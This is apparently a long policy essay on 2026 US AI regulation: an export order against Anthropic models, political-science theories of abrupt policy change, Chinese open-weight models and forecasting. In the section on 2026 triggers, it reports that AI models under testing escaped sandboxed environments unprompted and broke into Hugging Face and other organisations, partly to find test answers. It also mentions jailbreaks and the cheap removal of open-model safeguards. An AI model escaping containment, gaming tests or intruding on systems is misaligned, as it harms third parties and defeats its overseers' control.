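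Foreign competitors gain even when a government treats all its own laboratories alike. Linthicum expected foreign customers to move gradually to models built in their own countries, although he thought Europe had no real competitor to the American ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington cut off access have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or find less restrictive partners. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warns that tighter rules in the West could let companies in less regulated places develop faster. This warning is plausible, even though companies often say such things when they want lighter rules, because Kimi K3 and its successors were good enough to take the business.

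Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, speculated on the first day that some people worried about human extinction, perhaps including Anthropic's own staff, might welcome the order because it could slow AI down. The order can't have slowed AI development much, since training continued, but it did lead to some useful safety work. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for grading jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into real attacks and how easy they are to find. Anthropic also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks. But some of its best people had spent two weeks on a jailbreak that revealed little that weaker models couldn't do.

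The order may also discourage laboratories from being frank about danger. Anthropic had warned loudly about Mythos's hacking ability and had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber guardrails in the month before launch. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. Another laboratory might describe its next model in less alarming terms, which would give officials and defenders less warning.

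A restriction on every laboratory would do more for safety than one on Anthropic alone, because no laboratory would fall behind the others by complying. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. The whole industry would have to include the Chinese laboratories, which an American export order cannot stop from training models.

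## Why government policy on AI can change abruptly

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, he set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his staff were preparing to act as gatekeepers for the most powerful new models. In June 2026 his commerce secretary forced two of those models off the market. Political scientists have long studied reversals like this, mostly in older fields such as nuclear power and disaster relief. They can explain fairly well why a government neglects a problem for years and then does a great deal about it at once, but they are much worse at predicting when this will happen.

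### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from biology, where it describes species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. They think government policy behaves similarly, partly because attention is scarce. A president or a legislature can think seriously about only a few problems at a time, so most policies continue from year to year with small adjustments. Institutions also resist change. An American bill usually has to pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president, and it can fail at any of these steps. A problem can therefore grow for years before anyone acts, and by then the change needed is large.

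*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares abrupt policy change to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of rock in place while pressure builds, and then a small push can make them slip a long way at once.

Suppose pressure for rules on some technology grows by one unit a month. An official who can act alone responds whenever the pressure reaches two units, making a small change every two months. A legislature that acts only at 24 units does nothing for two years, then changes policy as much in a week as the official did in those two years.

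Scholars first noticed the pattern in single issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco, according to *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium*. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) then looked for it across the whole federal budget. They argued that yearly changes in spending would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) if governments adjusted gradually, while uneven attention would produce many tiny changes and some huge ones.

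The data fit the second pattern. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) updated the work with 3,581 yearly changes in categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2009. Most changes were close to zero, few were medium-sized, and far more were extreme than a bell curve would predict.

Their measure of this is called L-kurtosis. To see how it works, pick four of the yearly changes at random and put them in order of size. If most changes are tiny and a few are enormous, the middle two will usually be close together, while the outer two will sometimes be very far apart. L-kurtosis compares the average gaps:

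L-kurtosis = (gap between the outer two − 3 × gap between the middle two) / (2 × gap between any two changes)

For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this gives

(2.059 − 3 × 0.594) / (2 × 1.128) = 0.123

Changes in U.S. federal spending have an L-kurtosis of 0.571, on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and is higher when small changes are mixed with occasional very large ones. Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar pattern in Belgium and Denmark, whose parliamentary systems are supposed to respond more smoothly to voters. In all three countries, changes were more extreme where decisions were harder to make.

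Besides friction, another possible explanation is that some problems themselves change suddenly. Disaster relief accounted for 26 of the 360 most extreme changes in the American data, and hurricane damage varies widely from year to year. Social Security accounted for none, and the number of pensioners grows slowly. Both explanations probably apply to AI policy, since models sometimes improve suddenly and Congress acts slowly.

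Spending changes were about as likely to be extreme in a president's first budget year (about 10.1%) as in later years (10.0%). But budgets need Congress's approval, while a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders without it. AI policy made by executive order may therefore be more sensitive to elections than these figures suggest.

### Focusing events

Governments usually act on a neglected problem only after something draws attention to it. Political scientists call a sudden, rare and harmful event that does this a focusing event. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can reveal a policy failure, mobilise people to correct it and open a "window of opportunity" for change.

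Many of these windows close without any action. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The response after that depended on the event and on who was already organised around the issue, because some groups try to draw attention to a disaster and others try to limit it. Press coverage, deaths and damage, and the number of people affected all influence how much attention an event gets.

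Disasters can do great harm without leading to much government action, as hurricanes show. In lecture slides on disasters that changed policy, Birkland could think of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced American state policy as much as events like the Northridge earthquake. Florida's statewide building code still did not take effect until 2002, ten years after Andrew. Earthquakes may have had more influence partly because engineers and seismologists had proposals ready and kept pressing for them.

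One event can also draw attention away from another problem. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his finding that after the September 11 attacks the American government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. He thinks this shift contributed more to the failures after Hurricane Katrina than the division of powers between federal and state governments did.

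### What happened with other technologies

The partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, caused no known deaths, but it frightened people, who could follow it on television for days. American regulators issued no new operating licences for about a year, then demanded better-trained operators and better control rooms. Those changes lasted. The effect on construction is harder to judge. Electricity companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected, and dozens of reactors already under construction still opened. The accident helped turn an existing slowdown into a halt of more than thirty years.

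The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 reversed nuclear policy in Germany but not in the United States. Only months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. Within days, it ordered the seven oldest to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023. American regulators required new safety equipment but approved two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the accident. Both governments were responding to the same accident, but Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, important state elections that month and a 2002 phase-out law that politicians could revive.

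The US government paused funding for some virus research in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that included the possible exposure of dozens of workers to anthrax. The pause covered gain-of-function experiments, here meaning work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It applied only to federal money, so privately funded research could continue. It stopped 21 projects at first, though officials later let 10 resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension.

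Italy's data-protection regulator was able to act quickly because it already had the power it needed. At the end of March 2023, less than two weeks after a leak of some ChatGPT users' data, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Regulators elsewhere in Europe opened inquiries under the same law, but none of them blocked ChatGPT.

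The theft of data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, led to much less. In 2017 the company disclosed that hackers had taken the personal details of about 147 million people, roughly half or more of American adults. Its chief executive left, Congress held angry hearings, and the company later paid a large settlement. Congress made credit freezes free, but it passed no general law on how companies must protect personal data. The harm was spread thinly, most of the people affected never saw any sign of it, and lawmakers had no agreed bill to pass.

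Serious harm was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a crackdown. Officials who could act without a vote imposed the quickest restrictions, and they usually lifted them once they had a fix or a new procedure. Germany's nuclear phase-out took a few months longer to settle but was still law twelve years later.

### The triggers of 2026

AI policy in the United States had at least five triggers in 2026. Two of them led to binding restrictions.

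| Trigger | Binding restrictions | Bills, requests and voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Export controls on two later Anthropic models | Testing agreements, voluntary review before release |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July | None | Kill-switch bill, Senate inquiries |
| Resignation at Anthropic, September | None | Senate talks on a safety law |
| Opposition to data centres | One-year moratorium in New York | Proposals in other states |
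| Cryptography findings, December | None by 5 December | Request to pause research, call to upgrade encryption |

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed minds in the White House, although it hardly fits the definition of a focusing event because it revealed a dangerous ability rather than an accident. In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

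President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled. He said of America's lead over China, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. According to King & Spalding, it required the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on cyber defence, but these apply to federal agencies, not AI companies. The first binding restriction on an AI company's models came ten days later, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. The immediate cause was a jailbreak of a newer model, and Mythos Preview was only an indirect cause.

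**The Hugging Face intrusion** looks much more like a textbook focusing event. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their guardrails removed, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Nobody had told them to do this, and the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that they had been out for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then checked its records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. Meta disclosed similar events.

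On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. They could move so quickly because they had already written it. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that in June Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. An article posted by Lieu's office puts the maximum penalty at $20 million a day.

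Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). But by early December Congress had passed none of these bills. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House's meeting with the leading AI companies in early August produced only the voluntary framework that the June order had called for.

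California already had a law on serious AI incidents, but it did not require OpenAI to report this one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The most immediate restriction came from OpenAI itself, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), paused some work on its models and delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices.

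The muted official response resembles the one after the Equifax theft. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered any public models. Most voters lost nothing, but a similar intrusion that shut down a hospital or a power grid would put far more pressure on officials to use whatever powers they had.

The most discussed event was the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) identifies his resignation as the main reason that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began work on a bipartisan safety bill. OpenAI was also urging Congress to act. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent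 Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill.

By the next day, Congress had nearly lost its chance to pass AI safety legislation before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, by the same reporters, described the Klobuchar–Cruz talks as at a standstill. A Republican objection then blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, though *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed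 two of his other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. Lawmakers could evidently still pass uncontroversial bills, but they disagreed about what an AI bill should contain, the election was near, and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

**Opposition to data centres** had been growing for some time. Opponents worry about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and on 18 July they held 142 protests in 42 states. Several technology companies had tried to calm them in March with a White House pledge to pay for their own electricity, but the pledge is not legally binding (The Decoder, *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. The order restricts construction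 rather than AI models, and companies can build in other states. If many states did the same, however, laboratories would struggle to get the computing power they need for future models.

**The cryptography findings** are too recent to judge. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research, and it has also urged immediate action to upgrade encryption standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Unlike a resignation, these findings affect the government's own secrets, so officials have a strong reason to keep paying attention after news coverage ends.

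These cases fit punctuated equilibrium reasonably well. The Commerce Department and New York's governor could act alone and did, while Congress passed no law despite repeated shocks. The theory's supporters might say that pressure is building for a much larger change. That may be right, but Congress's inaction so far is also consistent with it never acting.

### What makes a crackdown last or fade

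A restriction made by executive order is usually easier to reverse than one made by statute, because the resistance that makes a law hard to pass also makes it hard to repeal. In 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to give officials the results of their safety tests. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). Germany's nuclear phase-out was set by statute, and it survived a change of government and the gas shortage of 2022, which delayed the last closures by only a few months.

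Congress has more draft legislation on frontier AI to draw on than it did in September. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities. Its emergency powers, which would let the commerce secretary halt models, would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if a detailed bill has no chance of passing today, lawmakers could pass it after the next scare.

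Public opinion favours some restraint. In a survey published in June, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and a poll for Hashim and colleagues' publication, *Transformer*, found in December that voters want the next president to support a slowdown. These answers do not show how strongly people care, or whether they would accept the drawbacks. People living beside a planned data centre have a reason to keep complaining for years, while someone who read about the Hugging Face intrusion may forget it in a month. But elections can keep public attention on an issue, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have discussed a House committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony.

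AI companies have often managed to weaken rules before they take effect. Their objections and David Sacks's helped cut the review period in the June order from 90 days to 30. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed its successor only after the legislature had softened it under industry pressure. But companies sometimes want the government to act. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest told the White House it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Companies can also shorten a restriction by giving officials something to announce, as OpenAI did in Italy and Anthropic did with its new filter in June.

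Competition with China makes a general pause harder to sustain, because a pause would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. It is less of an obstacle to restrictions that apply only to foreigners, and can even strengthen the case for them. American controls on selling advanced chips to China have lasted since 2022 under two presidents, although both changed the details. An agreement with China could make a wider pause easier to sustain. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools such a pause would need, including ways to verify compliance.

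## How proliferation and crackdowns provoke each other

When a strong model spreads beyond its developer's control, officials have a reason to restrict AI. Restricting a model then gives its customers a reason to look for one that nobody can switch off, usually an open-weight model. In theory this cycle could repeat. In 2026 the launch of Kimi K3 tested whether a model's spread would lead to restrictions, and the June order against Anthropic tested whether restrictions would lead to further spread.

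### From Kimi K3 to talk of a ban

US officials had been looking for ways to restrict Chinese models for at least a year before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their open models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these ideas, but some of those officials had left by July 2026.

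K3's launch revived the idea of a crackdown. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions the same day. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then spent weeks debating what to do. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

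The accusation that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable 5 was weak. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July when K3 came out. Moonshot could still have distilled K3 from older Claude models.

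According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Amodei denies ever advocating a ban, and OpenAI later joined the industry letter in defence of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two laboratories would use the government to lock in their market position, and argued that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. David Sacks, the White House adviser, took their side and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

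The administration held back from restricting Chinese models and turned to making American open models more competitive. Diplomacy may have mattered as much as lobbying, since industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finished in August did not settle whether to restrict Chinese models. One specialist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this was a separate fight over access and procurement.

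### What the government has done since

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on distillation by six Chinese developers | Published in September | Nothing |
| Rule on remote use of advanced chips | In force since 19 November | Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them |
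| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Not yet law in mid-October | Defence Department use of Chinese models and their derivatives |
| Entity listing over distillation | None by mid-October | Trade with the listed developers |

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommends defences but does not ban anything. The two bills would mostly affect government suppliers, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

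The chip rule is the only measure in the table that binds companies so far. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most such exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

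K3 may have contributed to this rule, but it was not the only cause. The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and the Treasury's head had suggested sanctions over K3. The rule also followed a scandal about chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

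The first path therefore got as far as officials seriously considering a ban on the models. They then restricted the chips that Chinese companies use to build the next ones.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked. The report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*).

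### Did the June order send customers to open models?

Analysts quickly predicted that it would, based on customers' incentives. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a note quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, thought that uncertainty about access to future American models gave open ones a big advantage.

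The data on what customers did are much harder to interpret. On Vercel's marketplace, open models' share of tokens almost doubled between June and August, but it had already more than doubled between April and June, before the order could have had much effect. K3's release in July and DeepSeek's very low prices may also explain some of the rise. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than a third between May and July, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers.

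A better test would compare customers in different countries. Suppose the open share rose from 30% to 50% among foreign customers and from 30% to 45% among American ones. Both groups had access to cheap models and K3, so the extra five points among foreign customers might be explained by their fear of being cut off as foreigners. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. Nobody appears to have published such figures.

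There is good evidence that large companies use Chinese models, but they chose them for other reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports from the House investigation that an Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. The committees began investigating in April, two months before the order, and attribute companies' choices to cost, customisation and performance.

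Governments were also interested in open models well before June. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 23 use an existing open-weight model for at least some of their work. A later edition of the index could show whether that share grew after the order. For now, the evidence is mostly statements of intent, such as the growing demand for national control over AI described in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

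The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that by switching to Chinese open models, Europe would only be exchanging one dependency for another. Nobody can switch off the copy a government already has, but the government would still rely on a Chinese company, and on Beijing, for the next model.

Restricted access may also encourage rivals to build their own models. A July brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that state-aligned Chinese cybersecurity firms called for domestic models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and that Z.ai responded with its own products. But Anthropic, rather than a government, had limited access to Mythos Preview in April, and Chinese laboratories would surely have wanted such a model anyway.

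### Beijing's decision

China could end most of this spread by telling its companies to stop publishing weights. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). About ten days later, Moonshot launched K3, and Xi gave a speech that encouraged open source but also called for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

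Chinese legal scholars have been working on a compromise. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a round table convened by the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle keep technology central to national security closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the public.

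On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, with simplified licences for open-source exports. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Public comment closed on 15 November.

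The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, which is nearly the reverse of Lutnick's June letter. A Chinese company could sell foreigners access to its best model as a hosted service without a licence but might need one to publish the weights. If the final rules keep this distinction, they will give developers a reason to withhold the weights of their best models even if Beijing never orders them to.

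Chinese developers and officials still have strong reasons to continue with open releases:

- **Computing power.** DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China has only 5% of America's, which makes it useful to have other companies host the models.
- **Chinese chips.** Domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights are public.
- **Trust.** A product director at Z.ai said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so the company had to be open to get into that market.
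- **Time to react.** American laboratories will probably run into new dangers first, which may let Beijing stop a risky release before it happens.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change Beijing's mind, because the state already monitors its internet closely. Beijing might change its mind if other countries blamed a Chinese model for a cyber disaster, or if one were proven capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies could also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model to itself, then published the top version of Qwen 3.8 while seeking a share of the revenue from companies that host it.

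### If Chinese open releases stopped

Very little would change on the first day, because everyone would keep the models they had downloaded. The capability lag would grow until somebody outside China published a better model. If the lag started at four months and the better model took nine months to arrive, the lag would reach 13 months. American companies are trying to develop replacements. Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open model in October. But the House committees found no American open model that could compete on both price and performance.

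Prices would stay low for work that existing open models can do, since hosting companies would still compete to run them. Closed laboratories would keep their lead longer, so they could charge more for newer abilities and earn more from each training run. Chinese companies might still undercut the closed laboratories with hosted models, if they had enough chips and customers were willing to send them data.

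Defenders would have more time to prepare for the next jump in models' hacking ability, and a model with dangerous new abilities in biology would be less likely to be released for free download. But defenders who need to run models on their own machines would have only ageing ones. Foreign researchers would also find it harder to examine Chinese laboratories' models. If Beijing announced the change in advance, developers might hurry to publish their best models before the deadline.

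### What an American ban could reach

An American ban would do little about copies that people already have. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. As the House committees point out, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose its origin. Huawei and ZTE equipment was easier to find, because inspectors could see it on towers, yet Congress still had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

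Some of the tools officials discussed are also a poor fit. Sanctions work partly by blocking payments, but Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developers for their models. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, but the list mainly controls what others may export to a company, and Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

A ban would have far more effect on organisations that are easy to inspect and have a lot to lose. Cloud companies are the most important, because few customers own the hardware to run a model as large as K3, and even Airbnb runs Qwen on a service provider's machines. Moonshot and Alibaba now want some hosts to share their revenue, and sanctions could block those payments. Government purchasing rules could also affect other customers. If the FIREWALL Act barred agencies from buying software built on a Chinese model, a supplier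 might remove the model from its product entirely rather than maintain two versions.

Large regulated companies might give up Chinese models without a ban. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough regulatory risk to make such companies avoid them. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, he warns against frightening the big cloud companies too, because that would "drive startups to sketchier providers". Ball's employer would benefit from the policy he describes, but the warning is sensible because officials can inspect a large American host more easily than an obscure foreign one.

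Rules on derivatives would be the hardest to enforce. The Senate's defence bill covers models made from a restricted one by further training, merging or distillation, but officials would often struggle to prove where a renamed model came from. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside each product. That would help honest suppliers check what they are selling, but criminals and foreign attackers would ignore both it and the ban.

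### A ban or one safety test?

Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for dangers involving hacking, biology and loss of human control. A company could offer a model in the United States only if the model passed. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already requires developers to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* also recommends common testing over a global boycott of Chinese models, which it predicts would be very hard to enforce.

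A test has the advantage of depending on what a model can do, whereas a ban based on nationality would let through a dangerous American open model and block a harmless Chinese one. Competitors could also exploit a ban more easily than a test. The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", so its signatories may find a common test easier to accept than a ban.

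To be fair, the test would have to treat open and closed models differently. Testers could examine a closed model with its safeguards on, because that is how customers will use it. They would have to remove an open model's safeguards first, because attackers can do the same. The House committees estimate that removing them from Z.ai's latest model costs a few thousand dollars. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results. Open developers would probably complain, but the results would reflect a real difference in risk.

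Testing does not solve the problem of enforcement. If an open model fails a test after its developer has published it, American hosts can remove it, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The test would have to come before publication, which for Chinese models requires Beijing's cooperation. The American and Chinese governments could discuss this in the dialogue they set up in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents.

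A safety test also wouldn't address dependence on Chinese suppliers or the accusations of distillation. Just Security proposes sending disputes over copying to the International Trade Commission, which can bar goods that infringe intellectual property, although a downloadable file is harder to stop than a shipment. A narrow ban on Chinese models in military and other sensitive systems seems a reasonable response to dependence, because tests can miss hidden faults and the government knows what it buys. Banning ordinary businesses from using a model that passes the test is much harder to justify.

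### When the loop would die down

Whether the two paths reinforce each other depends on how strong each reaction is. Suppose each unit of restriction causes *a* units of extra spread, and each unit of spread causes *b* units of new restriction. An initial restriction of 1 then leads to another of *ab*, then (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

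With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the total is about 1.4, so the loop soon dies down. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8, each round is 20% larger than the last, and the loop grows until something changes.

Nobody can measure these numbers, but both reactions look fairly weak in 2026. The June order ended after 19 days, before most customers had time to rebuild their software around another model. K3 led to weeks of debate but no ban.

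The spread of open models can also make a crackdown less likely. Companies that rely on these models lobby to keep them, and 179 had signed the industry letter before several of the largest technology companies joined. Open models also make it less useful to restrict closed ones. Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, the government gains little by denying foreigners access to a closed model of similar ability.

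Laboratories can weaken the loop by protecting their models. Zhou reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its new defences cut the reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Sacks has suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to act.

The November chip rule could slow the spread of capable models or speed it up. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to American models' outputs at the same time, which should slow development of their next models. But a company that can't rent enough chips to serve foreign customers has more reason to publish its weights and let others run them.

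A disaster traced to an open model would make officials much more likely to act, and the South Korean break-ins may be an early example. A second American order that cut off allies for months would give customers time to leave and a good reason not to return. If both happened in the same year, the weak reactions of 2026 would be a poor basis for predicting the response.

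## Why sudden breaks are hard to forecast

Forecasters do best with events that happen often, in public and on a similar scale each time. Government crackdowns on AI are rare and vary widely in length, and thieves may steal model weights without anyone finding out. Forecasters can still estimate the probability of either event, but reasonable people who count the cases differently can disagree by a factor of two or three.

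### Estimating a rate from one event

The US government has forced a frontier model off the market only once, with its June 2026 order against Anthropic. To estimate the yearly chance of such an order from one case, a forecaster can assume that orders arrive at random, at a constant but unknown average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of no order in the next *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The forecaster averages this chance over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record best.

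The result also depends on what the forecaster assumed about the rate before looking at the record. A common assumption for someone who knows nothing, the Jeffreys prior, works like adding half an event to the count. After one order in *T* years, it gives

chance of another within *t* years = 1 − (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^1.5

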